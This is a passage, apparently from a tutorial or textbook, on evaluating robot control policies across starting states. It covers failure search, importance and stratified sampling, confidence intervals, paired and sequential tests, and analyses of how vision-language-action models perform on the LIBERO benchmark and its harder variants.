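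The study used different settings for different bodies, and it compared those settings on the same relay test it used for the main results. On Hopper, the failure rate from other SAC agents' states ranged from 9.8% to 23.6% depending on the setting, and the main result is the lowest figure. If the setting was chosen using these results, 9.8% is probably too low. A separate validation set is meant to prevent this bias. On Humanoid, every setting gave a failure rate below 10%, so the improvement does not depend on which one was chosen.

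A relay test covers only states that competent agents pass through. The teaching laboratory would learn little from it about a cart-pole that someone has just bumped, unless one of the strangers had also been bumped and recovered.

### Searching for starts that fail

Testing from random starts is an inefficient way to find rare failures. If a policy fails from one start in 100,000, a test of 10,000 random starts has less than a 10% chance of including a failure. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues warn in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) that random testing can miss failures entirely and lead people to deploy unsafe agents.

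Their method trains a second network to predict whether the agent will fail from a given start. A good agent fails too rarely to provide enough examples, so the network learns from weaker agents. The evaluator then uses the network's predictions to choose which starts to run. In a simulated humanoid task, the method took a median of 33 episodes to find a failure, compared with 110,000 for random testing. In a driving task, the medians were 5 and 1,000.

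According to DeepMind (2019), this finds in minutes failures that would otherwise take days to find or go unnoticed. DeepMind also describes a simpler approach without a failure predictor, in which an optimization program searches directly for conditions where the agent's expected reward is lowest.

The predictor works best if strong and weak agents fail from similar starts. If a strong agent has a weakness that the weaker ones lacked, the predictor could rank the starts that expose it as safe, so it is still useful to test random starts from a wider range.

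The share of episodes that fail in such a search can't be used as the policy's failure rate, because the search deliberately chooses difficult starts. Suppose that 1% of the laboratory's starts are at the edge of the track, and the policy fails from 20% of those and from none of the others. Its true failure rate is 0.2%. If a search takes half of its 1,000 starts from the edge, about 100 episodes, or 10%, will fail.

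The evaluator can correct for this by weighting each episode, a technique called importance sampling:

failure rate ≈ (1/N) × Σᵢ [ p(sᵢ) / q(sᵢ) ] × fᵢ

Here N is the number of test episodes, p(sᵢ) is the probability of starting in sᵢ when the policy is in use, and q(sᵢ) is the probability that the search chooses sᵢ. The value of fᵢ is 1 if episode i fails and 0 otherwise. In the example, each failure has a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02, so the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.2%, which is correct.

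The correction requires knowing q for every start, and q must be above zero wherever the policy can fail. Many searches return only the worst start they can find, without these probabilities. Even when q is known, the estimate can be unreliable. If 30% of real starts come from a region that receives only 0.1% of the search, each failure there has a weight of 300. One such failure in 1,000 episodes would raise the estimated failure rate by 30 percentage points.

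*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* therefore treats finding failures and estimating their probability as separate problems. A later method by Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues combines the two in simulation, searching for different kinds of failure and estimating how often they occur.

A set of starts chosen because one policy fails from them can also distort a comparison between policies. If an evaluator collects 100 starts from which policy P fails and tests both P and Q on them, P will fail nearly every time, while Q may do well even if it is no better overall. A fairer set would include starts found by searching equally thoroughly for failures of each policy.

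### Starts left by real failures

An evaluator can also let policies run normally and save the states their mistakes lead to. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *LIBERO-Recover* with six robot models on the LIBERO household tasks. The models are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The researchers used a separate model to find, from video, where each failed run first went wrong, then took the corresponding state from the simulator.

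The benchmark contains 2,178 such starts from 130 tasks, in four levels of difficulty. At level 1, the robot only has to repeat the action that failed. At level 2, it has to change its approach, for example because a pot has tipped over and needs a different grip. At level 3, it must restore an object to a usable state before it can continue, and at level 4, it must clear away something else that is now in the way.

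The table compares success rates in per cent for two of the models.

| LIBERO task set | GR00T N1.5, usual starts | GR00T N1.5, after failures | OpenVLA-OFT, usual starts | OpenVLA-OFT, after failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 92.0 | 5.7 | 97.6 | 15.6 |
| Object | 92.0 | 26.0 | 98.4 | 32.6 |
| Goal | 86.0 | 26.3 | 97.9 | 24.6 |
| LIBERO-100 | 76.0 | 13.3 | 94.5 | 19.3 |

On the Goal tasks, OpenVLA-OFT led by almost 12 points from the usual starts but was slightly behind after failures. Success rates were generally lower at levels 3 and 4, and all six models scored 0.0% at level 4 on LIBERO-100. Some of the detailed figures may be copying errors, because OpenVLA-OFT and another model, π₀, have identical results in seven of the sixteen combinations of task set and level.

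Some of the zeros may also come from starts from which no policy could succeed. Four people with experience controlling robots reviewed the videos and judged whether the proposed recovery was physically possible. Operators recovered from 413 other failure scenarios, but Liu and colleagues used those for training and excluded them from the test. A successful run by an operator or a planner from each test start, as in step 4, would be stronger evidence that recovery is possible.

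The test doesn't reproduce each failure exactly, either. Each scenario runs ten times, with the objects moved by up to two centimetres. Half of the runs start with the gripper open and half with it fully closed, whatever its position at the time of the failure. A robot that had picked up the wrong object might start with that object released. Several of the tested models also belong to the same families as the models that produced the failures, so a model may face situations created by its own mistakes, which puts it at a disadvantage.

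Liu and colleagues then trained two models on a mixture of ordinary demonstrations and 3,184 recoveries performed by people. GR00T N1.5's average success after failures rose from 17.8% to 21.2%, but its average from the usual starts rose only from 86.5% to 87.2%. OpenVLA-OFT improved after failures on all four task sets, but its success from the usual starts on LIBERO-100 fell from 94.5% to 91.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that a robot in an ordinary run must also notice that something has gone wrong, and that practice starting after a failure may not teach this.

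## Scoring a policy across starting states

The overall success rate across test starts can completely miss a region of starting states where the policy performs poorly. If 2% of starts belong to such a region and the evaluator draws 100 starts at random, the chance that none of them comes from that region is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. The evaluator would need 149 random starts to be 95% sure of including at least one.

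Averages can also hide differences between policies. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two policies on placing an energy bar on a tray, running each policy twice from each of ten starting arrangements. The first succeeded in 13 of its 20 runs and the second in 14. Both always failed from one arrangement, but their other failures mostly came from different arrangements. When the first policy failed, it usually didn't grasp the bar or dropped it. The second picked up the bar every time but sometimes put it in the wrong place.

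### Weighting the regions

*Stratified sampling* fixes the number of episodes in each region in advance, so it can't miss a region. Here are some made-up results for the balancing policy in the teaching laboratory, with 100 episodes in each of its four regions.

| Region | Successes out of 100 | Share of starts in use |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 99 | 60% |
| Returning | 95 | 20% |
| Falling | 80 | 15% |
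| Edge | 40 | 5% |

The average over all 400 episodes is 78.5%, but only because a quarter of the test starts are at the edge. To estimate the success rate in use, the evaluator weights each region by its share of the deployment starts:

J ≈ Σₖ wₖ p̂ₖ

Here wₖ is region k's share of the deployment starts and p̂ₖ is the policy's success rate there in the test. The result is 0.60 × 0.99 + 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 92.4%. Its standard error is the square root of Σₖ wₖ² p̂ₖ(1 − p̂ₖ)/nₖ, where nₖ is the number of episodes in the region. This is about one percentage point, compared with 1.3 for 400 starts drawn at random from actual use, of which only about 20 would be edge starts.

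The formula fails if the evaluator never sampled a region. Without any edge episodes, the other three regions contribute 90.4 points and the edge could add anything from 0 to 5, so the evaluator can conclude only that the success rate is about 90% to 95%. A program that drops the empty region and rescales the other weights would report 95.2%, which is correct only if the policy does as well at the edge as it does on average elsewhere.

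Correct weights are also not enough if the test starts within a region don't represent those in use. If the edge starts in the test mostly have a slow cart and those in use mostly have a fast one, the estimate will still be wrong.

The weights can change which policy ranks first, as they did for the cup-handling policies P and Q. In *Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning*, Wu (2024) reports that a fixed timetable for traffic lights ranked fifth of six methods on a standard benchmark but first on intersections modelled on Salt Lake City.

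Importance sampling helps when failures are very rare. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) estimates a failure rate of about 0.036% for the Go2, a four-legged robot. At that rate, 100 failures would take about 280,000 random episodes, so the study samples risky scenarios more often.

### How much could be chance

Imagine a policy that succeeds in 95 of 100 episodes from training starts and 82 of 100 from test starts. The gap is 13 points, with a standard error of

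√(0.95 × 0.05 / 100 + 0.82 × 0.18 / 100) ≈ 0.044

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 4 to 22 points. The gap is probably real, but it could be minor or serious. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many episodes. With only 20 episodes from each set, 19 successes against 16 would give a gap of 15 points, and a method suited to small samples would give an interval from about −7 to 37.

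The standard error formula isn't useful when every episode succeeds, because it then gives zero. Instead, we can ask which failure rates are compatible with seeing no failures. If the true failure rate is 3%, the chance of no failures in 100 episodes is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a perfect score still allows a failure rate of about 3%. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of episodes. The same calculation applies to each region separately, so if only five of the 100 episodes started at the edge, the failure rate there could be as high as 45%.

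Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, recommends the Wilson interval, a confidence interval for success rates that still works when all or none of the episodes succeed. Estimating a success rate to within ten points takes about 100 trials in the worst case, when the true rate is near 50%. Most studies of robot hands run far fewer. Of the 113 papers on learning methods in the survey, 89 included experiments on a real robot, and Abuelsamen found no trial count in 19 of those. Among the 39 that clearly reported the number of trials per task or condition, the median was 15 and the most common number was 10. With eight successes in ten trials, the Wilson interval runs from 49% to 94%.

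Kress-Gazit and colleagues instead express the uncertainty as the probability that one policy is better than the other. They start by treating every success rate as equally likely and then update on the results. Two pancake-flipping policies succeeded in 15 of 18 and 11 of 17 runs, which left an 11% chance that the second was actually better. With ten times as many runs at about the same success rates, there would be almost no doubt that the first was better.

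### Repeated runs from the same start

These calculations assume that each episode's starting state is drawn independently from the distribution of starting states. In Kress-Gazit and colleagues' shirt-folding test, each policy instead ran five times from each of five starting states, and the success rates were 72% and 80%. Even if all 25 runs per policy were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about −16 to 32 percentage points.

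The outcome depended much more on the starting condition than on the policy, so the repeated runs added little information about other starts. A standard approximation for the number of independent runs that such a test is worth is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the total number of runs, m is the number from each start, and ρ measures how similar the outcomes from the same start are. If ρ is 0.5, the 25 runs are worth about eight. If the start completely decides the outcome, ρ is 1 and they are worth only five. An evaluator who wants the average over many starts should therefore usually run one episode from each of 25 starts instead. Abuelsamen makes a similar point about unfamiliar objects, where the number of objects matters more than the number of trials with each.

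Repeating the same starts is still useful for detecting changes. After the laboratory reorganization, the shirt-folding policy dropped from 13 successes in 20 runs to none in 8. If nothing had changed and the runs were independent, a result this bad would happen by chance about once in 480 times. From two of the starts, the policy had succeeded in all ten earlier runs, then failed in all four later ones. With new starts, the evaluator might have blamed the starts for the drop. It makes sense to keep a few fixed starts as a regular check, alongside a larger and more varied test.

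### Comparing two policies from identical starts

When two policies run from the same starting states, the evaluator can compare their results from each one. The table shows made-up results for policies R and S from the same 100 starting states.

| | S succeeds | S fails |
|---|---|---|
| **R succeeds** | 70 | 5 |
| **R fails** | 15 | 10 |

R succeeds from 75 of the 100 shared starts and S from 85. If each policy had been run from a separate set of 100 starts, the confidence interval for the difference would be about −1 to 21 points, so S's lead could easily be chance. The paired interval is narrower, from about 1.5 to 18.5 points. Only the 20 starts where the policies disagree help show which is better, and S succeeds from 15 of them. McNemar's test compares this split with 20 flips of a fair coin, which would split at least that unevenly about 4% of the time.

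Pairing helps most when the policies usually succeed and fail from the same starts. Abuelsamen calculates that 57 shared starts give a good chance of detecting a 20-point difference if the policies disagree on 30% of starts. If they disagreed on half, the same formula would give 96, about as many as each policy would need in an unpaired test. Studies of robot hands do not report how often policies disagree, so 57 is only a rough figure for planning.

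In simulation, two policies given the same random seed can still start from different states. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) describes how this happens when one seed controls the whole program. Setting up a larger neural network uses more random numbers, so the simulator picks its starting state from a later point in the sequence. The paper recommends separate seeds for the agent and the environment. Storing the starting states and reusing them for both policies also avoids the problem.

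On a real robot, someone has to recreate each start by hand. In *Mulligan* (2026), a study of data collection for robot learning, the operator sets out the objects for one start and runs every policy from that arrangement before moving to the next. The policies have anonymous labels that are reshuffled for each start, and the operator learns which policy was which only after the session. This keeps the operator's expectations out of the scoring. Running all the policies in one session also makes a change in the laboratory less likely to affect only one of them. *Mulligan* adds its evaluation runs to later training data, so each later round needs new starts to test the policies on starts they haven't trained on.

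### Using fewer trials

Checking the results after every few trials and stopping once one policy is clearly ahead produces too many false alarms with an ordinary significance test. Testing at the 5% level at five evenly spaced points raises the chance of declaring a difference between two equally good policies to about 14%.

A *sequential test* allows for repeated checking. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) introduced one called STEP for results that are simply success or failure. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended the idea to partial credit and other scores between 0 and 1. Their method, N-SCORE, keeps a running total of evidence that starts at 1. After each pair of trials, it updates the total:

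new total = old total × [1 + ξ × (new policy's score − old policy's score)]

The number ξ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly each result counts, and the method chooses it using only earlier results. If ξ stays at 0.5, a pair in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies the total by 1.5, and a pair in which only the old one succeeds halves it. When the total reaches 20, the evaluator can stop and conclude that the new policy is better. If the new policy is not better, the total does not grow on average, and the chance that the total ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

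Snyder and colleagues applied both tests to existing results from five simulated and five real robot tasks. The table shows the total number of trials for both policies.

| Setting | Fixed number of trials | STEP, success or failure | N-SCORE, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |
| Real robot | 500 | 376 | 286 |

Partial credit saves trials because it records how far a failed attempt got. On the real apple-cutting task, N-SCORE detected a difference in partial credit after 29 trials per policy, while STEP detected none in success rates after all 50. But a policy can earn partial credit while rarely completing the task. In Kress-Gazit and colleagues' study, a third pancake policy would earn a fair amount because it flipped the pancake in all 23 runs, yet it completed the whole task in only four.

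Early stopping can also leave regions untested. An evaluator who begins with the easy starts may stop before reaching the hard ones, so the order should be random. Even then, a test that stops after 12 pairs has probably included no starts from a region that contains 2% of them. The evaluator can use a sequential test to choose between policies, but should still run a fixed number of episodes in each region that matters.

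Simulation can sometimes reduce the number of real trials needed. Abuelsamen describes a method by Badithela and colleagues that runs the policy from some starting states both in simulation and on the robot, then uses the differences to correct the simulated results. It saved up to a quarter of the real trials when simulated and real results were closely related, and none when they were nearly unrelated.

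### One policy or the method that trained it

All the intervals so far describe finished policies. Running the same training method again can produce a much better or worse policy, because the new run starts with different random network weights and collects different experience. An engineer choosing a training method needs to account for this variation, though one choosing which of two finished policies to install can ignore it.

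If an evaluator trains R policies and tests each from N random starts, the variance of the average score is roughly

σ²(runs) / R + σ²(episodes) / (R × N)

where σ(runs) is the standard deviation between training runs and σ(episodes) is the standard deviation between single episodes of one policy. Suppose these are 10 and 40 points. With five training runs and 100 episodes each, the standard error is 4.8 points. Increasing the test to 10,000 episodes per policy only lowers it to 4.5. Spreading the original 500 episodes over 20 training runs instead lowers it to 2.9.

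A few training runs can easily miss a rare failure. Patterson and colleagues found that about 5% of DQN's training runs did very badly on PuddleWorld, a simple navigation task. Ten runs would include none of these failures about 60% of the time, which would make the average too high and the method look more reliable than it is. In this case, about 20 runs were enough to show the variation, and about 30 gave an accurate average. Patterson and colleagues consider five runs too few for strong claims in almost all cases. *AdaStop* (2023) sets the number of runs as results come in, rather than in advance.

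A confidence interval for the average score gets narrower with more runs, even if the policies themselves vary widely. A *tolerance interval* is meant to contain the scores of a chosen share of the policies, such as 90%, so it stays wide if they vary. A tolerance interval is more useful to someone who will train only one policy and must use it.

Wu suggests averaging only the middle half of the results to show typical performance without the influence of outliers. Patterson and colleagues warn that this can hide the failures that matter. The danger is at least as great with starting states, because the discarded worst quarter of episodes could include every start from a region where the policy fails.

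*Mulligan* trained each real-world policy only once, and it notes that its error bars cover uncertainty from testing but not variation between training runs. Its real-world results are therefore stronger evidence about those policies than about the methods that produced them.

### Finding the cause of a low score

A low score can have several causes. In the table, a reference policy is one that already does the task well, such as a hand-written controller.

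| Result | Possible explanations | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Lower score on held-out starts | The policy memorized its training starts, or the held-out starts happen to be harder | Run a reference policy on both sets, then train on more starts and see whether the gap shrinks |
| Lower score only on wider starts | Training did not cover those states, or they are harder for any policy | Train another policy from the wider starts and compare the two there |
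| Failure in one region | Training did not cover it, the network is too small to handle every region, or the region is harder | Train one policy only in that region and another on all regions, with more practice in the weak one |
| Low scores everywhere | Training failed, the network is too small, the task is very hard, or the test has a fault | Run a reference policy through the same test, then train for longer or with a larger network |
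| Success at high cost | The policy is slow or rough, or the starts require more time and effort | Compare its time, energy and smoothness with a reference policy's from the same starts |

For example, policy P succeeded with only 20% of fallen cups. The engineer could train a specialist on fallen cups alone. If it succeeded with 95% of them, fallen cups would not be too hard to pick up. The engineer could then train one policy with half its starts on upright cups and half on fallen ones. If this policy did well with both, P probably just lacked practice with fallen cups. If it improved on fallen cups but got worse on upright ones, the network might be too small, in which case a larger one should do better on both.

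A specialist's failure is harder to interpret, because fallen cups may be hard to pick up or the training may have gone badly, as it probably did for the Amidar agent that learned without enemies. Repeating the training several times makes bad luck a less likely explanation. If a planner finds a successful sequence of actions, the task can be done from that starting state.

A policy trained in the test region can also help estimate how much of a drop in score comes from harder starts. In *Learning to Locomote*, the narrowly trained Walker2D policy lost 2,449 points when tested from the widest starts. Up to 1,874 of those points could be due to harder starts, but the number may be lower because a better-trained policy might score more from the same starts.

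In *RoboRecover*, every policy performed worse when started partway through a failed execution, but performance dropped much more for some than for others. Harder starting states alone probably don't explain why the drops differed so much.

With many regions, one may look bad by chance. If an evaluator compares two equally good policies in ten regions, using a separate test at the 5% level in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. The evaluator can correct for this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests, a simple method that Patterson and colleagues describe for comparisons between training methods. The evaluator can also run new starts from a region that looks bad before changing the training.

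A successful policy may still need work if it is slow. In Kress-Gazit and colleagues' bowl-pushing test, one successful run took four seconds. Another run of the same policy took 15 seconds because the arm moved back and forth above the bowl before touching it. If a reference policy also takes 15 seconds from that starting state, the state probably explains the delay, but if it takes only four, the tested policy should be faster.

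## Robot manipulation and the LIBERO benchmark

LIBERO is a set of simulated household tasks and one of the most widely used benchmarks for comparing robot policies. The best policies now complete over 95% of the standard test episodes. The starting positions in these episodes are held out from training, but they are within a few centimetres of the ones used in training. Many of these policies fail when an object or the robot arm starts farther away from its training positions.

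### Models that learn by imitation

The networks tested in *LIBERO-Recover* are *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" into arm movements. Developers usually start with a network already trained on huge collections of images and text, then train it on recordings of robots at work. Many recent models output a short sequence of movements at a time. The model in *HINT-WAM* (Phuong, Li and Wang, 2026) plans 32 steps, carries out the first ten, then takes new camera input. It is one of a related family called *world action models*, which also learn to predict how the scene will change.

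Most of these policies learn by imitation instead of reinforcement learning. People record themselves operating the simulated arm, about 50 times per task, and the network learns to reproduce their movements. The network never acts during training, so its training starts are the states in which the recordings begin, and it trains only on states that the demonstrators passed through. Shared starting states cause the same problem as in reinforcement learning, but an imitating policy also gets no practice in dealing with its own mistakes.

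The standard LIBERO test has four suites of ten tasks. Each task has 50 fixed initial states, and the policy runs once from each, for a total of 2,000 episodes. *MANIPSCOPE* (Li, Li et al., 2026) measured how much the position of the object the robot has to move varies across the 50 states.

| Suite | What distinguishes its tasks | Shift of the object across the 50 states |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | Where the object is | About 3 cm, at most 8.6 cm |
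| LIBERO-Object | Which object to pick up | At most 1.9 cm |
| LIBERO-Goal | What to do, in one shared layout | About 3 cm, at most 4 cm |
| LIBERO-10, also called LIBERO-Long | Longer tasks with several steps | About 5 cm |

### Held-out starts from the same small area

According to Phuong and colleagues, the benchmark's designers generated the fixed test states separately from the demonstrations, so they are not copies of the training starts. Phuong and colleagues also report that most published results come from using these states in the same way.

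Phuong and colleagues also checked whether a policy had adapted specifically to the fixed test states. They took a policy trained by imitation and tested it on LIBERO-90, a larger collection of 90 tasks. The policy succeeded in 80.94% of 1,800 episodes with randomly placed objects and 78.88% of 4,500 episodes from the fixed test states. A policy that had memorized the test states should have done better from them. The two-point difference has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so it could be due to chance.

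This is good evidence against memorized test states, but the random placements were presumably drawn from the same small areas as the fixed ones. Li and colleagues report that LIBERO places objects within 5-centimetre squares in the Object suite and mostly 2-centimetre squares in the Spatial and Goal suites. The gripper on LIBERO's Franka arm opens to about 8 centimetres, so an arm that always reached for the middle of a 2-centimetre square would often grasp a narrow object without using the camera to find it.

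Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, describe the overlap formally. They write a task as an instruction l, an environment e and a rule G that decides whether the robot has succeeded. The environment has three parts:

e = (W, O, R₀)

W is the visual setting, including the background and lighting, O is the set of objects, and R₀ is the objects' initial arrangement. Between training and the standard test, l, W, O and G stay the same, and R₀ changes only slightly. A high score therefore shows that a policy can repeat trained tasks from nearly the same arrangements. This takes more than replaying a recording, but the test can't reveal whether the policy would fail to find an object 20 centimetres from its position in training.

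### Moving the objects

Zhou and colleagues built a version of LIBERO in which they varied the objects' appearance and positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself and the surroundings. They tested three well-known models, OpenVLA, π₀ and its successor π₀.₅, with 50 episodes per task.

In their abstract, they write that existing models score over 90% on the standard test and that performance "collapses to 0.0%" under their changes. This is true of only some models and some changes. In the benchmark's online results, as reported by Li and colleagues, OpenVLA and π₀ scored 0.00 on all four suites when the objects were moved, while π₀.₅ scored between 0.08 and 0.38, with its highest score on the Goal suite. Scores fell much less when the objects' appearance or the wording of the instruction changed. The 90% figure also overstates OpenVLA's performance on the standard test, where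 it averages 76.5% according to Huang, Zhang and Xie (2026) in *PREM*.

Zhou and colleagues also found the collapse in a separate experiment, in which they moved the object by increasing distances. OpenVLA and π₀ failed every time once the object was more than 0.2 units from its usual place, and the limit for π₀.₅ was about 0.4. If these units are metres, as is usual in such simulators, the limits are 20 and 40 centimetres. Often the arm went to where the object had been in training. When the researchers removed the salad dressing, the arm still closed its gripper in the usual place, and when they put a can of alphabet soup there, it picked up the soup.

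The standard test can also hide a large difference between two policies. Huang and colleagues added a visual memory to π₀.₅, which lets it use what the camera saw earlier in the episode. On the ordinary Object suite, this raised success from 98.2% to 99.0%, a difference too small to notice reliably in a test of 500 episodes. With the objects moved, it raised success from 16.2% to 67.4%. Across all four suites with moved objects, π₀.₅ averaged 25.7% and the version with memory averaged 43.1%, so even the better policy failed in more than half of the episodes.

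### When an object's name means a place

Li and colleagues used the Object suite to test one explanation for why a model that has learned from millions of images would reach for an empty spot. In the suite's ten training tasks, the object to pick up is always in one of two places, so a policy can succeed by learning which place goes with each object's name, without learning what the object looks like.

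The researchers left the scene unchanged and replaced the object's name in the instruction with the name of another object on the table. They tested π₀.₅ and a second model, StarVLA.

- When the newly named object stood in the other of the two usual places, both models moved it first in at least 99% of 100 runs.
- When it stood anywhere else, π₀.₅ moved it first in 49 of 400 runs and StarVLA in none.

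In most of those 400 runs, the arm went to where the named object had stood in its own training task, although a different object now stood there. π₀.₅ did this 295 times and StarVLA 391 times. Both models responded to the instruction, but they apparently used the object's name to choose a memorized location rather than to find the object.

Li and colleagues made this last count only after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than a confirmed prediction. The demonstrations also never show the arm grasping anything in the other places, so some failures could come from unfamiliar movements. But difficulty with an unfamiliar grasp would not explain why the arm went to the wrong object nearly every time.

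If the salad dressing never moves more than 1.9 centimetres, a policy that has only memorized its position can get the same score on the standard test as one that recognizes the bottle.

### Changing the arm's starting pose

An evaluator can also leave every object in place and start the arm from a different position. *LIBERO-Plus* by Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) makes this change and six others, which alter the camera angle, lighting, background, image noise, instruction wording and object layout. Researchers have since used the benchmark to test newer models, including the world action model introduced in *ΔWAM* (2026) and a version of ABot-M0 that Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained for *RoboSeed*.

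The table gives success rates in per cent. The last column names the study that reports them.

| Model | Standard starts | Changed arm pose | Changed layout | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 4.1 | 31.6 | Fei and colleagues |
| π₀ | 94.2 | 6.6 | 70.4 | Fei and colleagues |
| Nora | 87.9 | 41.1 | 63.9 | Fei and colleagues |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 37.2 | 77.1 | Fei and colleagues |
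| UniVLA | 95.2 | 50.3 | 34.3 | Fei and colleagues |
| ABot-M0 version | 96.75 | 60.77 | 79.08 | Ma and colleagues |
| π₀.₅ | 96.9 | 77.5 | 85.7 | *ΔWAM* |
| X-VLA | 98.1 | 89.7 | 71.8 | *ΔWAM* |
| ΔWAM | 98.2 | 96.2 | 58.4 | *ΔWAM* |

Five of these models score within 1.5 points of one another from the standard starts, but their scores range from 37% to 96% when the arm's starting pose changes. The ranking can also reverse. π₀ leads Nora by six points from the standard starts but trails it by more than 34 points from changed poses, although it still leads when the layout changes.

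ΔWAM lost only two points when the arm started in a different pose, while Fast-WAM, the design it builds on, fell from 97.6% to 44.5%. ΔWAM was trained to predict how the camera image would change, with extra weight on changes that depend on the robot's actions. It learned from LIBERO's official demonstrations, without the large collections of robot recordings that several competitors had used, so narrow demonstrations don't make failure from new arm poses inevitable.

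But ΔWAM lost almost 40 points when the layout changed, and did slightly worse there than Fast-WAM. Testing only new arm poses would have made it look almost perfectly robust to new starting states, just as testing with random positions failed to expose the agents that had memorized their mazes.

π₀ scores 70.4% under changed layouts in LIBERO-Plus but zero with moved objects in LIBERO-PRO. These results are compatible because the LIBERO-Plus score averages over two kinds of layout change, adding extra objects and moving the target object. When Fei and colleagues separated them, extra objects made little difference to π₀ and several other models, while moving the target object lowered success sharply.

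### Different figures for the same model

Studies disagree on some models' success rates from changed arm poses. Fei and colleagues report 6.6% for π₀. *ΔWAM* lists 6.0% for π₀ and 40.8% for a rerun of the same model. The rerun's standard score was three points lower. Fei and colleagues also report higher rates than *ΔWAM* for UniVLA (50.3% versus 46.2%) and for a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four suites at once (30.6% versus 21.7%).

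Chance or changes to the benchmark could explain small differences, but a jump from 6% to 41% needs another explanation, such as different training or a different test setup. A model's name is therefore not enough to identify the policy behind a score. A new method that beats the older π₀ score by 30 points may be no better than the rerun.

One of the totals also looks wrong. *ΔWAM* gives its model's overall success rate across all seven kinds of change as 87.8%. But the model's seven success rates average about 82.8% when weighted by how many of the 10,030 test variants belong to each kind, using the counts listed by Ma and colleagues. The same calculation for π₀.₅ gives 85.6%, almost exactly the 85.7% in the table. Either one of ΔWAM's figures is a mistake or its developers counted the variants differently. ΔWAM would rank ahead of π₀.₅ overall at 87.8% but behind it at 82.8%.

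Sampling error is a smaller concern in this test. The ABot-M0 version succeeded from 942 of 1,550 changed arm poses, which gives a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. But each variant runs only once, so the results can't show whether a policy would succeed again from the same pose.

### Policies tuned by reinforcement learning

A growing number of developers train a model by imitation and then improve it with reinforcement learning in the simulator. Because the policy now acts for itself during training, developers must choose where its practice episodes begin. LIBERO's 50 fixed states per task are convenient because the simulator can load them directly. If the policy practises from those states and the developers then report the standard score, they are testing it from the same states it trained on. Readers therefore need to know where the practice episodes began before treating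 the score as held-out.

Phuong and colleagues show that keeping training and test starting states separate takes little effort. They let an imitation-trained policy practise on each of the 90 tasks from 20 random placements that were not used in the test. They then added 1,454 of its successful episodes to the demonstrations and trained on the mixture, a simple relative of reinforcement learning. Success from the fixed test states rose slightly, from 78.88% to 79.62%.

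Practice from the usual starts also has little left to teach a policy that is already good at them. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a common method that runs a group of episodes from the same initial state. Each episode earns a reward R of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the method then computes

advantage = (R − group average) / group standard deviation

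Training makes actions more likely if they come from episodes with a positive advantage and less likely if they come from episodes with a negative one. If every episode in a group succeeds, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. A policy that succeeds 97% of the time would complete every episode in a group of eight about 78% of the time. Practice from harder starts would produce more groups it can learn from.

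Fei and colleagues tested RIPT-VLA, a policy tuned in this general way by adding reinforcement learning to OpenVLA-OFT. Here are both models' success rates in per cent.

| Test | OpenVLA-OFT | RIPT-VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Standard starts | 97.1 | 97.5 |
| Changed arm pose | 37.2 | 36.7 |
| Changed layout | 77.1 | 76.5 |
| Changed camera angle | 59.7 | 58.3 |

The tuned policy did slightly better from the standard starts and slightly worse in six of the seven changed conditions. Most of these differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. Reinforcement learning did no clear harm, but it didn't visibly reduce the 60-point drop from changed arm poses either. This isn't a strong test of the method, because OpenVLA-OFT was already so close to the maximum score from the standard starts that tuning could produce little gain to carry over to the changed conditions.

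Tang and colleagues started from a much lower success rate. They took a general reasoning model with 27 billion parameters, which works through a problem in words before answering, and trained it to control the arm by reinforcement learning alone, without demonstrations. Its success rate on LIBERO rose from 1.6% to 74.4%.

Part of that gain can't come from familiar starting states. After the first 148 training steps, which used only the Spatial, Object and Goal suites, the model completed 39.0% of episodes on LIBERO-Long, up from 0.4% before training, although it had never practised a LIBERO-Long task. After further practice on two tasks in another simulator, the trained model also succeeded in 18 of 30 trials on a real two-armed robot, while the untrained model succeeded in none. The 95% interval for the trained model's success rate is about 42% to 75%, but the real uncertainty is larger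 because some trials repeated the same scenes and objects.

On LIBERO-PRO, the new model succeeded in 62.1% of episodes and π₀.₅ in 53.3%, which reverses their order on the standard test, where π₀.₅ leads by about 22 points. The reversal resembles the case of policies P and Q, but it depends on the type of change. The LIBERO-PRO scores combine four kinds of change, and in one of them the robot has to perform a different task in a familiar scene. There the new model scored 57.4% and π₀.₅ only 0.75%. If the four kinds count equally, the new model averages about 64% over the other three and π₀.₅ about 71%, so the new model's overall lead comes entirely from the new tasks. The other three kinds are moved objects, reworded instructions and restyled objects, and the last two barely affect π₀.₅.

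We also can't attribute the new model's lead over π₀.₅ to reinforcement learning alone, because the models differ in other ways. The new model reasons in words and chooses where the gripper should go next, and the robot's own controller works out the joint movements. π₀.₅ outputs movements directly. The models also differ in size and in their training before any robot data.

### Is a moved object a new task?

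Defenders of the standard test can reply that a policy trained with the bowl in one place has learned to pick up a bowl from that place. On this view, moving the bowl by 20 centimetres creates a new task, and failing it is not evidence of how well the policy learned the original one.

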